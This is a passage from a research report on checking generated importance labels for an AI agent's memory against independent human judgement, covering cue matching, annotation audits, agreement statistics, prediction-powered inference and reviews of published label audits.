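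The same could happen with filler. A reader will agree that "Thanks, that helps!" is filler, and will agree again about the next hundred turns like it. A specification should therefore also request borderline cases. This removes the cue that comes from making every example obvious. It also means that more of the data will be borderline turns, which most need human judgement because their specification labels are the least reliable.

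### Removing cues from the writer and the instruction

If the same writer produces both classes, a system can't tell them apart by who wrote them, as it might with LoCoMo-Noise. The prompts for the two classes should also be as similar as possible, since a cheerful example in the filler prompt can lead to exclamation marks in every filler turn.

Data from one generator still contain patterns specific to that model, so the researcher should repeat the whole exercise with other models and with specifications that other people have written. Suppose length has an AUC of 0.77 with the first generator, 0.70 with the second and 0.58 with the third. The sampling interval for the first, roughly 0.73 to 0.81, would then greatly understate the uncertainty. Pooling the three sets would make it harder for a system to rely on patterns specific to one model, but any pattern common to all three, such as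 short filler, would remain.

Holding out part of the specification, as Han did with dialect markers, tests whether a signal works beyond the cases used to choose it. A researcher might list ten kinds of substantive turn, including changed bookings, allergies and invoice details, and ten kinds of filler. She would set the importance weights using seven kinds of each and calculate the AUC on the other three of each. This removes the advantage of having seen the same kinds of turn before. It doesn't help with cues present across all twenty kinds, such as length and position, so she also has to deal with those directly.

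### Matching length and position

A researcher can remove length as a cue by giving both classes the same range of lengths, setting each turn's word count before deciding whether it will be filler. She can remove position as a cue by placing filler at random points in the session, although a polite goodbye in the middle of a conversation would look odd.

Asking the model for a certain length is not enough, because the extra words may change the label. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to lengthen scientific claims without changing their meaning. The model padded the claims with phrases such as "as is well known", which add an assertion. In a first batch of 46 padded or elaborated claims, 67.4% had changed in strength according to most annotators. Three revisions of the prompt didn't fix this, but a program that rejected a fixed list of such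 phrases brought the figure down to 10.9%. Lengthening filler can also change the label, because a model that has to stretch "Thanks, that helps!" to 15 words may well mention the peanut allergy to fill the space.

A rule meant to remove length as a cue can also reverse it. RewardBench, a collection of paired answers for testing models that judge quality, has a rule meant to keep the preferred answer from being the longer one. Chen and colleagues found that the preferred answer was longer in 40.3% of the released pairs, so a program that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, a similar collection, did better because it includes every answer in three styles. A program that used only surface features such as length and punctuation was right on 54.7% of RM-Bench's pairs.

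Even perfect matching has a drawback, because length may really be related to importance. For example, 70% of important turns in real conversations might be long, compared with 30% of unimportant ones.

| Source of the turns | Important turns that are long | Unimportant turns that are long | AUC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Generated, with no instruction about length | 90% | 20% | 0.85 |
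| Generated, with lengths matched | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Length looks more useful in the unmatched data than it is, and its value can't be measured in the matched data. After matching, the weighting rule from the agent-memory study would give length no weight, and the agent would lose a useful signal. Medical researchers accept a similar limitation when they match patients and healthy people by age, since the study can then no longer show whether age affects the disease.

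Matched data is still useful for testing the other signals. If embedding surprise separates important turns from unimportant ones of the same length, it can't be doing so merely because long turns are more surprising. The researcher could also generate all four combinations of long or short and important or unimportant, then weight them to match real conversations. She would need people to judge a sample of real turns to find the right proportions. But the generated text can't provide evidence about how useful length is, because the specification fixes the lengths and the procedure would only return the 0.70 she put in.

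### Reporting what the simple cues can do

Whatever the design, a researcher should report how well length alone and position alone predict the labels. These baselines show how much of a result each cue could explain, although they don't remove the cue. If a combined importance score had an AUC of 0.80 on the agent-memory data, where length alone has an AUC of 0.77, the other signals would have added little.

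Chen and colleagues define validation power as people's agreement with the labels minus that of the best surface-only predictor, with both corrected for chance. If people reach 0.90 and length alone reaches 0.88, there is almost no room to show that a system does better than length alone. In one set of 5,078 pairs whose labels came from the way each item was generated, a surface-only predictor was right 99.6% of the time. They point out that such labels can all be correct and still be useless for validation.

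But a high baseline doesn't prove the labels are at fault. On four public collections of paired answers, the surface-only predictor was right on 55% to 67% of pairs, and it did best on the collection labeled by human votes. People may simply prefer longer answers, or length may correlate with something else they value. To help others investigate such cases, Chen and colleagues recommend releasing a record of the condition that produced each item. For the 483 turns, that would mean publishing the exact instruction with each turn, so anyone could check whether a request for filler had also been a request to be brief.

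## How should the labels be checked against independent human judgement?

Three or four people could check the 483 turns from the agent-memory study in a few days. The check needs a clear question about importance, at least two annotators who had no part in making the data, and some real conversations to compare with the generated ones.

### The question for the annotators

The question must state what the memory is for and how long the information has to stay useful. For a general assistant, it might be, "If the assistant forgot this message, how much less could it help this person over the next three months?" Three months suits this corpus because the generated sessions span three simulated months.

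The question put to annotators doesn't mention substance or filler. Annotators who had read the generation specification would look for the features it asked for, and would probably agree with its labels more often than annotators who knew only the assistant's purpose.

*SLICE-Mem* offers a useful test for an independent audit. Its rubric counts a turn as worth storing only if the benefit lasts beyond the next few minutes. If a shop says that an order will be ready in 20 minutes and the customer replies that he'll be there to get it, the reply fails the test because the plan soon expires. But an audit shouldn't copy the rubric's rule that thanks, greetings and acknowledgements are rejected by type. The generator's specification probably defines filler in much the same way, so some of the agreement between the human and synthetic labels would come from the shared definition.

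Annotators should answer on a scale, for example from 1 (no loss) to 5 (serious loss), with a separate "can't tell" option. The team can group the ratings into two classes afterwards. If annotators could only answer yes or no, "I might switch to decaf at some point" and "I'm allergic to peanuts" could both get a yes.

### What the annotators see

The annotators shouldn't see the specification labels, the prompt, the ratio of the two classes or the scores on the four signals. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, used a similar procedure for a benchmark on whether an assistant should keep a piece of information, use it once, verify it or ask the user about it. Two people who weren't authors labelled 140 items without seeing the authors' labels, the reasons for them, the scenario categories, any model's output or each other's answers. A third person, under the same conditions,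 labelled the items on which the two disagreed.

Annotators need enough of the conversation to understand a turn. *SLICE-Mem* lets them use up to five earlier messages, but only to work out what the turn means. This is enough to interpret a reply such as "Yes, the second one". A fixed window also makes it harder for them to tell how far into the session a turn comes, which is useful because position is one of the signals under test. Later messages should stay hidden because they may reveal whether anyone needed the information.

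Each annotator should get the sessions in a different random order, with generated and real ones mixed together. If everyone worked through them in the same order, they would all be tired when they reached the same topics.

The team can't hide a turn's length from annotators, who may favour long turns. To test this, the team can write a short and a long version of each of 20 messages, keeping the content the same, and show each annotator only one version of each message. If the long versions get clearly higher ratings, the human labels will inflate the AUC for length.

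### One sample of generated turns and one of real turns

The team can measure label disagreement by comparing the specification labels on generated turns with human labels for the same turns. Real turns have no specification labels, but the team can use them to measure text mismatch by calculating how well length and the other signals predict human labels on those turns.

The generated sample can't do the second job, however large it is, because a message that the generator never writes can't enter it.

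In a study by Li and colleagues, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 on the 70 main test items, which the researchers had written themselves. A different pair reached 0.60 on 35 items based on real conversations. The second sample is small, and the change of annotators may explain part of the drop, but it would be unwise to assume that real turns are as easy to judge as invented ones.

The real sample should come from people who use the kind of assistant in question and have agreed to this use of their messages. A public collection is the second-best source. Li and colleagues started with 10,000 rows from a public collection and selected 40 user turns after automated privacy and safety screens and a quality review. Such screening protects people, but it may also remove the messy or personal messages that a memory system must handle.

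The real sample may also have to be larger. Real turns have no specification labels, so the team can't choose equal numbers from each class. If only 10% of real turns are important, 200 random turns will contain about 20 important ones. An AUC of 0.65 would then have a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.79 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. With 1,000 turns, the interval narrows to 0.59 to 0.71, but labelling them would take each annotator about eight hours at half a minute a turn.

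### A worked audit of 200 turns

Suppose the team draws 100 turns at random from each specification class. After a third annotator settles disagreements, the human annotators judge 12 of the "substantive" turns unimportant and 25 of the "filler" turns important.

The raw agreement is 163 out of 200, or 81.5%. But the audit sampled the classes equally, while the corpus has 377 substantive turns and 106 filler turns. To estimate agreement on the whole corpus, the team applies the 12% and 25% to the true class sizes:

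| | People say important | People say unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant as substantive | 331.8 | 45.2 | 377 |
| Meant as filler | 26.5 | 79.5 | 106 |
| Total | 358.3 | 124.7 | 483 |

Agreement is (331.8 + 79.5)/483, or 85%. Some of that would occur by chance, because both the specification and the annotators put most turns in the important class. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

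Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated but had the same totals:

p_e = (377 × 358.3 + 106 × 124.7) / 483² ≈ 0.636

κ = (0.851 − 0.636) / (1 − 0.636) ≈ 0.59

Without the reweighting, kappa would have been 0.63. Reweighting raises the agreement and lowers kappa even though the two error rates stay the same, so the team should publish the full table along with any single figure.

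A kappa of 0.59 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how well people agree with each other and how well models agree with people in 14 replicated studies, using Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between people. In the seven studies where people agreed better, their average was 0.61, and all but one of the models agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and the same models 0.29 to 0.44. A specification label at 0.59 therefore matches human judgement about as well as another person would if two annotators reach only 0.6 on the chat turns, but poorly if they reach 0.9.

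Krippendorff's alpha suits the graded ratings better than kappa. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance. It can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5, and it allows for missing ratings and more than two annotators.

For a share p of n turns, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For the filler turns this gives

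1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.085

or 8.5 points either side of 25%. This describes the filler that the same model would write if someone ran the same instruction again. There is much less uncertainty about the 106 turns in the corpus, because only six remain unread. Between 25 and 31 of them are important, or 24% to 29%. The interval for future filler is probably somewhat wider than 8.5 points, since turns from one session tend to resemble each other.

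The cutoff on the rating scale matters too. Suppose people's ratings of 3 or higher counted as important, and 15 of the 25 contested filler turns and 20 of the 88 uncontested substantive turns were rated exactly 3. Raising the cutoff to 4 would leave only 10 filler turns counted as important, but 32 substantive turns would then count as unimportant. The team should choose the cutoff before anyone compares the ratings with the specification labels, and also report the results for other cutoffs.

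These error rates don't determine length's AUC against human judgement, which also depends on what drives length. If length depends only on what people find important, dividing the 0.27 excess over 0.5 by 1 − 0.12 − 0.25 gives a human AUC of 0.93. If length depends only on the instruction, about 93% of the turns people call important were meant as substantive, as were 36% of those they call unimportant, so the excess shrinks to (0.926 − 0.363) × 0.27 and the human AUC is 0.65. The team therefore has to calculate the AUC from the turns themselves.

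### Calculating each AUC again

The simplest option is to label the remaining 283 turns too, which would take each annotator a little over two more hours. If the team stops at 200, it needs to weight each audited substantive turn by 3.77 and each audited filler turn by 1.06 when it calculates an AUC with the human labels. Without these weights, the result would describe a corpus with equal numbers of substantive and filler turns.

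The team then calculates the AUC for length twice on the same turns, once with each set of labels, and does the same for position, embedding surprise and recency. To find out how much the difference could owe to chance, it can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 50 sessions at random from the 50 in the corpus, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate both AUCs on the turns in those sessions and subtract one from the other.
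3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing whole sessions keeps related turns together. Using the same draw for both AUCs matters because a session with unusually long filler will often affect both. The difference between the AUCs can be clearly above zero even when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose the specification AUC is 0.77 with a standard error of 0.03 (interval 0.71 to 0.83), and the human AUC is 0.68 with a standard error of 0.035 (interval 0.61 to 0.75). If the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8 across the draws, the difference of 0.09 has a standard error of 0.021 and an interval of 0.05 to 0.13.

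Fifty sessions is a small number for a bootstrap interval. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using these intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, based on extensive simulations. The simulations didn't cover this exact case, but the team should still treat an interval that barely excludes zero as inconclusive. The team could also generate and label 50 more sessions.

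#### Comparing turns of similar length

The next step is to repeat the comparison using only pairs of turns from the same length band, such as 1 to 5 words, 6 to 15 words or more than 15. If embedding surprise has an AUC of 0.72 overall but 0.53 within the bands, it was mostly measuring length. If its AUC stays near 0.70 within the bands, it adds information beyond length.

Most filler is probably short, so the bands will be uneven. If the longest band has 150 substantive turns and 8 filler turns, an AUC of 0.60 there has an interval of about 0.41 to 0.79. Combining the same-band pairs from all the bands into one figure is better than relying heavily on any single band.

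#### Calculating the weights again

Finally, the team puts the human AUCs into the study's weighting rule. The human AUCs in this table are invented:

| Signal | Specification AUC | Human AUC | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.363 | 0.316 |
| Position | about 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.325 | 0.281 |
| Embedding surprise | about 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.293 | 0.368 |
| Recency | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

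Surprise now has the largest weight, although its own AUC has fallen slightly. The team should also calculate the weights in each of the 2,000 draws, because the three signals are so similar that their order could easily change between draws.

A change in weights matters only if it changes what the agent keeps. Kerestecioglu and colleagues describe a design that prunes the lowest-scoring 20% of events, which would be about 97 of the 483 turns. The team can score the corpus with both sets of weights and count how many important turns fall into the bottom 97 with each. If the old weights prune 14 important turns and the new ones prune 13, the disagreement over labels has made little practical difference.

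### Reading the results

With the real sample added, each signal has three AUCs. These are some patterns that might appear for length:

| Generated turns, specification labels | Generated turns, human labels | Real turns, human labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | Length is a usable sign of importance for this purpose |
| 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The model wrote longer turns because of the instruction |
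| 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Wrong labels hid part of the link between length and importance |
| 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.60 | The labels are good enough, but real users write differently |
| 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.77 | Two errors happened to cancel |

The last row is the easiest to misread. A team that saw only the first and third figures would conclude that the generated data had worked. But the 0.77 would be correct by chance, and a new generation specification could produce a different value.

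In the first row, the two AUCs on generated turns can also match when people dispute many borderline labels. The importance weights would then be fine, but anyone who used the same labels to train a classifier or choose individual turns to delete would be relying on labels that people reject.

If length predicts the human labels well in both samples, the team should go back to the short and long versions of the same messages. Readers who favour long messages will also favour them in real conversations, so the real sample cannot rule out that bias.

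### Keeping disagreement among the annotators

Some disagreements between annotators come from mistakes, and others from an unclear question. If several annotators have trouble with the same kind of turn in a pilot, the team should rewrite the question. But people can also read a turn carefully, understand the question and still disagree. "I've been struggling since the divorce" might get a 5 from someone who thinks an assistant should remember to be tactful, and a 1 from someone who thinks it has no bearing on the help the user wants.

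A majority vote turns both a 3–2 split and a unanimous verdict into the same label. To keep the difference, the team can let each turn count partly in both classes. If four of five annotators call a turn important, it counts as 0.8 of an important turn and 0.2 of an unimportant one. With p_i for the share who call turn i important, and s_ij for the usual score of 1, ½ or 0 when turn i is compared with turn j, the AUC becomes:

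AUC = Σ p_i(1 − p_j)s_ij / Σ p_i(1 − p_j)

The sums cover every ordered pair of different turns. If the annotators are unanimous about every turn, this is the ordinary AUC.

The team should also calculate the AUC separately for each annotator, because an average can hide disagreement between them. If length has an AUC of 0.76 against one annotator's labels and 0.58 against another's, a combined AUC of 0.67 describes neither of them. One annotator may be relying on length, or the two may want different things from an assistant. In the second case, a single set of importance weights will suit one kind of user better than the other, even if the team collects more labels.

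The team should publish every annotator's original ratings, including those that the third annotator overruled, so that someone with a different purpose can set a different boundary between the labels.

### Combining a few human labels with many cheap ones

Labelling thousands of turns by hand is expensive. A model could rate them all, but it may make systematic mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the model's error and correct for it.

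Suppose the team wants to know what share of filler turns people would call important. Let Y be 1 if people call a turn important and 0 otherwise, and let f be the model's answer in the same form. With N turns that only the model has labelled and n turns that both have labelled, the estimate is:

θ̂ = (average of f over the N turns) − (average of f − Y over the n turns)

For example, the model labels 18% of 5,000 new filler turns as important. On the 100 audited turns, it labels 20 as important, while people label 25. The model's figure is therefore 5 percentage points too low on the audited turns, and adding this difference to 18% gives a corrected estimate of 23%.

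The 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96√(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N)

where the two σ² terms are the variances of the model's error and of its answers. If the model and the people disagree on 11 of the 100 turns, the first variance is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075, in line with the formula for yes-or-no labels in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The interval is then 6.5 points either side of 23%, compared with 8.5 points from the human labels alone. To get the same precision without the model, people would have to label about 170 turns.

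Newer versions multiply the model's answers by a weight λ, so that a poor model counts for less:

θ̂ = λ × (average of f over the N turns) + (average of Y − λf over the n turns)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the model is biased. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings should be at least 0.4 for the method to be worthwhile. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.48 if 17 turns are on both lists of important turns. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels.

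The specification label can't replace the model here because it is the same for every filler turn. With f at 0 throughout, the formula would return the human sample's 25% with the same 8.5-point margin. The team needs a rating that varies within each class. For the whole corpus, the team can estimate the share of important turns separately for substantive turns and filler, then weight the two estimates by class size. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this and how to give each class its own λ.

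#### What the sampling has to look like

The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled turns are independent draws from the same source. This assumption fails if the team generated the 5,000 new turns with a revised prompt, if the provider has updated the generator since the first batch, or if people label only the turns that look interesting. A correction learned from generated turns doesn't apply to real ones, because the model may make different mistakes on them. To use the method on real conversations, the team has to draw the human-labelled turns at random from those conversations.

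Some methods use a model to select items for people to label, usually those with the least certain predictions, and weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes such methods and warns about deciding when to stop labelling. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if a team keeps labelling until the result looks good. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of turns to label beforehand. The alternative is to use intervals that stay valid however often the team checks the results.

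The formula above works for a share or an average, but not for an AUC, which compares pairs of turns. Arawjo provides a corrected version of the Mann–Whitney test, which is closely related to AUC, but it is for known groups whose scores come from a model. In the chat data, the model supplies the groups, and the score is length, which is known exactly. For a corpus of 483 turns, labelling every turn by hand avoids the problem.

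### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

High agreement between a model and people is not enough to justify dropping the human labels altogether, though researchers often cite it as a reason to do so. Arawjo shows that statistical tests on a model's raw ratings can still produce false findings, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical ratings, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect".

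Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a stricter comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the remaining people. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. It passes if, with this allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators.

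That test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth of its original level. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise by 0.04, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The model passes only if the resampling shows that a larger fall is unlikely.

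Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases with one standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each case. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on one set of texts and none passing on a set about persuasion. One image dataset had independent correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

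About 100 items are often enough for the test, though tasks with only two labels need more. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Where groups of people judge items differently, they suggest running the test within each group, with at least three labels per item from that group. They also offer a version that fails a model if its labels are too uniform, since this would hide the variation among people.

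The candidate in the calculation doesn't have to be a language model, so a team with three human labels per turn could enter the specification label as the candidate and check whether it agrees with people about as well as another person would.

Even if the model's labels pass, the AUC for length would still be in doubt, because the model's remaining mistakes could all favour long turns. Before using the model's labels to set the importance weights, the team should compare the AUC they give for each signal with the AUC from human labels on the same turns, as it did for the specification labels.

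## What have human checks of generated or automatic labels found?

Kerestecioglu and colleagues report no human check of the labels on their 483 turns, but other teams have had people check labels that came from an author, a generation specification or a model. These teams' agreement rates can't be pooled. Agreement of 97% on whether an answer matches a reference is weak evidence of agreement on whether a turn is worth storing, and checkers who can see the original label may be more likely to agree with it.

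### Labels for memory decisions

Li and colleagues took the most care over independence. Two outside annotators, working blind, agreed with each other on 66 of the 70 main test items (kappa 0.923). The final labels match the authors' original ones on 62 items (89%) and differ on eight. Since the annotators disagreed with each other on only four items, they must have independently rejected the authors' label and chosen the same replacement on at least four of those eight.

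The same outsiders unanimously confirmed every label on another 70 items. The authors had written those items from templates that follow the labelling rules, so the perfect score mostly shows that the items are clear-cut. The main test is also quite predictable. It has seven kinds of scenario, and always choosing the most common label for each kind is right 80% of the time. For example, nine of the ten items about facts that go out of date have the label "verify".

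The 36 items based on real conversations have a different mix of labels from the 70 in the main test. In 21 of the 36 (58%), the right action was to use the information once and then drop it, compared with 22 of the 70 (31%). Two of the 36 required asking the user a question, compared with 12 of the 70. The items based on real conversations are still partly artificial, since a researcher paraphrased what the assistant might store and gave every item the same invented situation 30 days later.

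*SLICE-Mem* labels user turns by whether they are worth storing, which is closer to what the agent-memory study means by importance. One person labelled 150 turns, 30 from each of five collections of conversations, and judged 84 worth storing. The three teacher models' decisions matched the person's on 140 turns (93.3%), which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.86.

The gate, a small classifier that decides what the system stores, was trained on the teachers' labels and some released annotations from another benchmark. Measured against the person's labels, it had an average AUPRC of 0.898 over three training runs. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of selected turns that are worth storing) against recall (the share of turns worth storing that the gate selects). A random ranking would score about 0.56, because 56% of the turns are worth storing. In one training run, the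 gate scored higher on turns that make sense alone (0.935) than on turns that depend on earlier messages, such as "Yes, the second one" (0.844).

At a threshold of 0.5, the gate selected 74.6% of the turns the person wanted to store. On its validation data, which has no labels from this person, it selected 86.6% of the positive turns. Differences between the two sets of turns may explain some of that gap. The finished system uses a threshold of 0.2, for which the audit gives no precision or recall.

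With only one annotator, nobody can tell whether the ten disagreements are the models' mistakes or the annotator's, or whether two people would have agreed on more than 93.3% of the turns. The annotator also applied the same criteria as the models, so the audit tests only whether the models follow the rubric.

In *Towards the "Digital Me"*, Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues (2025) built a chat agent that imitates a particular person. It retrieves memories partly by importance, which GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10. For comparison, 73 people read the same background about the person and rated the same 22 example memories. GPT-4o's ratings consistently fell within one standard deviation of the human responses, and Coll and colleagues conclude that the model can make authentic, empathetic assessments.

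This is a weak test. Suppose people's ratings of a memory average 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Any rating from 3 to 7 passes, and the test gets easier the more people disagree. With 73 raters, the average is accurate to within about half a point, so a rating of 3.2 would be clearly too low but would still pass. A program that answered 5 every time would pass on every memory whose average was between 3 and 7.

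The test also doesn't measure order, which retrieval and ROC AUC depend on. If two memories average 4 and 6, and the model rates them 5.5 and 4.5, both ratings pass even though the model has ranked the memories the wrong way round. Passing is still some evidence of agreement, since about a third of individual human ratings would fall outside the range if ratings follow a bell curve. But a correlation across the 22 memories, which the paper doesn't give, would have been more useful. All 73 people were also guessing what would matter to somebody else.

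### Generated labels on other tasks

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked specification labels on a large scale in *SynthAVE*. Their data tests whether a product description supports a stated fact about the product. If the description says "Silver Finish", the colour silver is correct, the colour black is incorrect, and a weight of 1.2 kg is unknown. The pipeline chose one of these three labels for each of 12,726 products before a model wrote the description.

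A panel of language models then judged every description, and an expert reviewed the 1,416 cases in which the panel's majority vote differed from the specification label. The published totals imply that the expert agreed with the panel on 786 of them, with the specification on 470, and with neither on 160. Replacing every disputed label with the panel's answer would have made 470 correct labels wrong.

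The expert's review found 946 wrong specification labels, which puts their accuracy at 92.6% if every undisputed label is right. To test that assumption, an annotator checked the labels of 400 undisputed cases and rejected 12. All 12 were among the 300 cases that had split the panel; the panel had been unanimous on the other 100. Scarinci and colleagues weighted these rates by how common each kind of case is and lowered their accuracy estimate to 90.5%.

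The average hides a large difference between the classes:

| Intended label | Products | Specification labels that survived review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5,980 | 97.3% |
| Unknown | 4,506 | 92.8% |
| Incorrect | 2,240 | 79.3% |

Like the 92.6%, these figures count undisputed labels as correct. Items meant to be incorrect make up 18% of the data and about half of the known errors. A model told to write an incorrect item can easily leave the fact out instead, which makes the right label "unknown".

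The difference matters for ROC AUC. If someone uses the data to test a detector of incorrect facts, with the other two classes combined as negatives, about 20.7% of the items labelled incorrect and about 2.2% of the others will be in the wrong class. If the detector's scores depend only on the true label, a true AUC of 0.90 will be measured as 0.81. A researcher who knew only that 5.5% of these two-class labels were wrong, and assumed the same rate in both classes, would expect 0.86.

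The annotator who checked the 400 undisputed cases could see the panel's labels and rejected 12 of them. A second annotator relabelled the cases without seeing the panel's labels. Scarinci and colleagues report that the two annotators agreed on 395 cases (kappa 0.98) and that the second rejected only five of the panel's labels. These figures can't both be right, because if the annotators differed on only five cases, the second must have rejected at least seven of the 12 labels that the first rejected. The overall estimate stays between 90% and 92% with either count of rejections.

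*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva et al., 2026) also started with specification labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote answers to school and university questions, following a separate instruction for each of eight classes that range from exact to contradictory. If a question asks for three European cities, a partial answer might name two, and an answer in another class might name all three but add a false detail about one. People relabelled 1,638 of the 8,827 answers, and their labels agreed with the specification at a kappa of 0.78, or 0.88 with a version of kappa that penalizes confusion between neighbouring classes less. Only one person labelled each answer, so there is no kappa between human labellers to compare with the 0.78.

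The highest agreement was for labels that a model gave to existing answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues had a language model mark answers from 36 other models as right or wrong, using a reference answer. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations on a random sample, and 97.5% matched the model's labels. This shows that a model can usually tell whether an existing answer matches a reference, but it doesn't show whether a model writes what a specification asks for.

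Even 2.5% disagreement can matter in a close comparison. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use the model's labels to score several automatic graders. On one set of multiple-choice questions, three of them get 98.3%, 98.5% and 98.6%, so labelling errors could easily change their order.

The audits also differ in how independent the checkers were:

| Audit | Who or what set the label | Who checked it | Was the original label hidden? | Result |
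|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The benchmark's authors | Two outsiders, and a third for disagreements | Yes | 8 of 70 labels changed |
| *SLICE-Mem* | Three models, after the text | One annotator | Not stated | 10 of 150 differed |
| Coll and colleagues | GPT-4o, after the text | 73 people | Not stated | Ratings within one standard deviation |
| Scarinci and colleagues, disputed labels | Generation specification | One expert | Not stated | 946 of 1,416 wrong |
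| Scarinci and colleagues, undisputed labels | Generation specification, with the panel's support | Two project members | Only from the second | 12 or 5 of 400 rejected |
| Yotkova and colleagues | Generation specification | Two annotators, one per answer | Not stated | Kappa of 0.78 |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | A model, after the text | 11 people | Not stated | 97.5% agreement |

The two projects that audited specification labels covered product facts and exam answers, which are more clear-cut than whether something is important. None of the memory audits tested whether a model told to write filler had done so. The error rate for the 483 turns could be lower than the 21% found for items meant to be incorrect, because filler is easy to write. It could also be higher, because people may disagree more about what an assistant should remember.

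### Why a panel of models has fewer votes than members

Scarinci and colleagues' panel had 21 judges, made up of seven models with three prompts each. If two judges always make the same mistakes, the second adds no information. To allow for this, Scarinci and colleagues estimate the number of effective votes from the number of judges, n, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

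With 21 judges and a correlation of 0.36, this gives 21/8.2, or about 2.6 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models, so varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three judges from different models were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The full panel was still more accurate than the best single judge, at 95.0% compared with 92.1%. These accuracies are probably a little too high, because most of the reference labels were based on the panel's own agreement with the specification.

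A unanimous vote is also less conclusive than 21 separate opinions would be. The annotator found no errors in 100 unanimous cases, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

Models can also share a bias towards approval. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then had the same models judge all of it. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong fix. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid.

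This weakness is hard to see in overall accuracy. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time on this data, while a program that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Voting reduces errors when most judges are right about an item, but here most judges missed most of the invalid items. The result also suggests that the judges tended to notice and miss the same errors. If each had independently caught 25% of invalid items, at least seven would have objected to the same item only about 4% of the time, roughly a fifth of the actual rate.

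Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting feedback that at least four judges objected to. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, but the researchers needed human labels to find the best number of objections. The most critical single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

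A judge with this bias would make filler labels look much better than they are. Suppose people would reject 25 of 100 filler labels, and a model catches a quarter of wrong labels and wrongly rejects 4% of right ones. The model would reject only about nine labels, six of the 25 wrong ones and three of the 75 right ones. Newer models may be less biased than those Jain and colleagues tested, but high agreement on mostly correct labels can't show that. To find out, the team has to measure how many of the wrong labels the model catches.

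### Scoring the same items with both sets of labels

None of these audits reports the ROC AUC of a two-class signal under both specification and human labels on the same items. Yotkova and colleagues come closest, with a score called CAP, which turns the reference and generated answers into statements and uses a language model to estimate how far each implies the other. They then calculate how often the more correct of two answers gets the higher score. This is similar to ROC AUC, but with eight ordered classes and no half point for ties.

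On the 1,638 answers that people checked, CAP ranked 84.9% of pairs correctly by the specification labels and 87.2% by the human labels, so the specification labels slightly understated its accuracy. A gap in this direction is expected if a score follows the meaning of the text and not the instruction.

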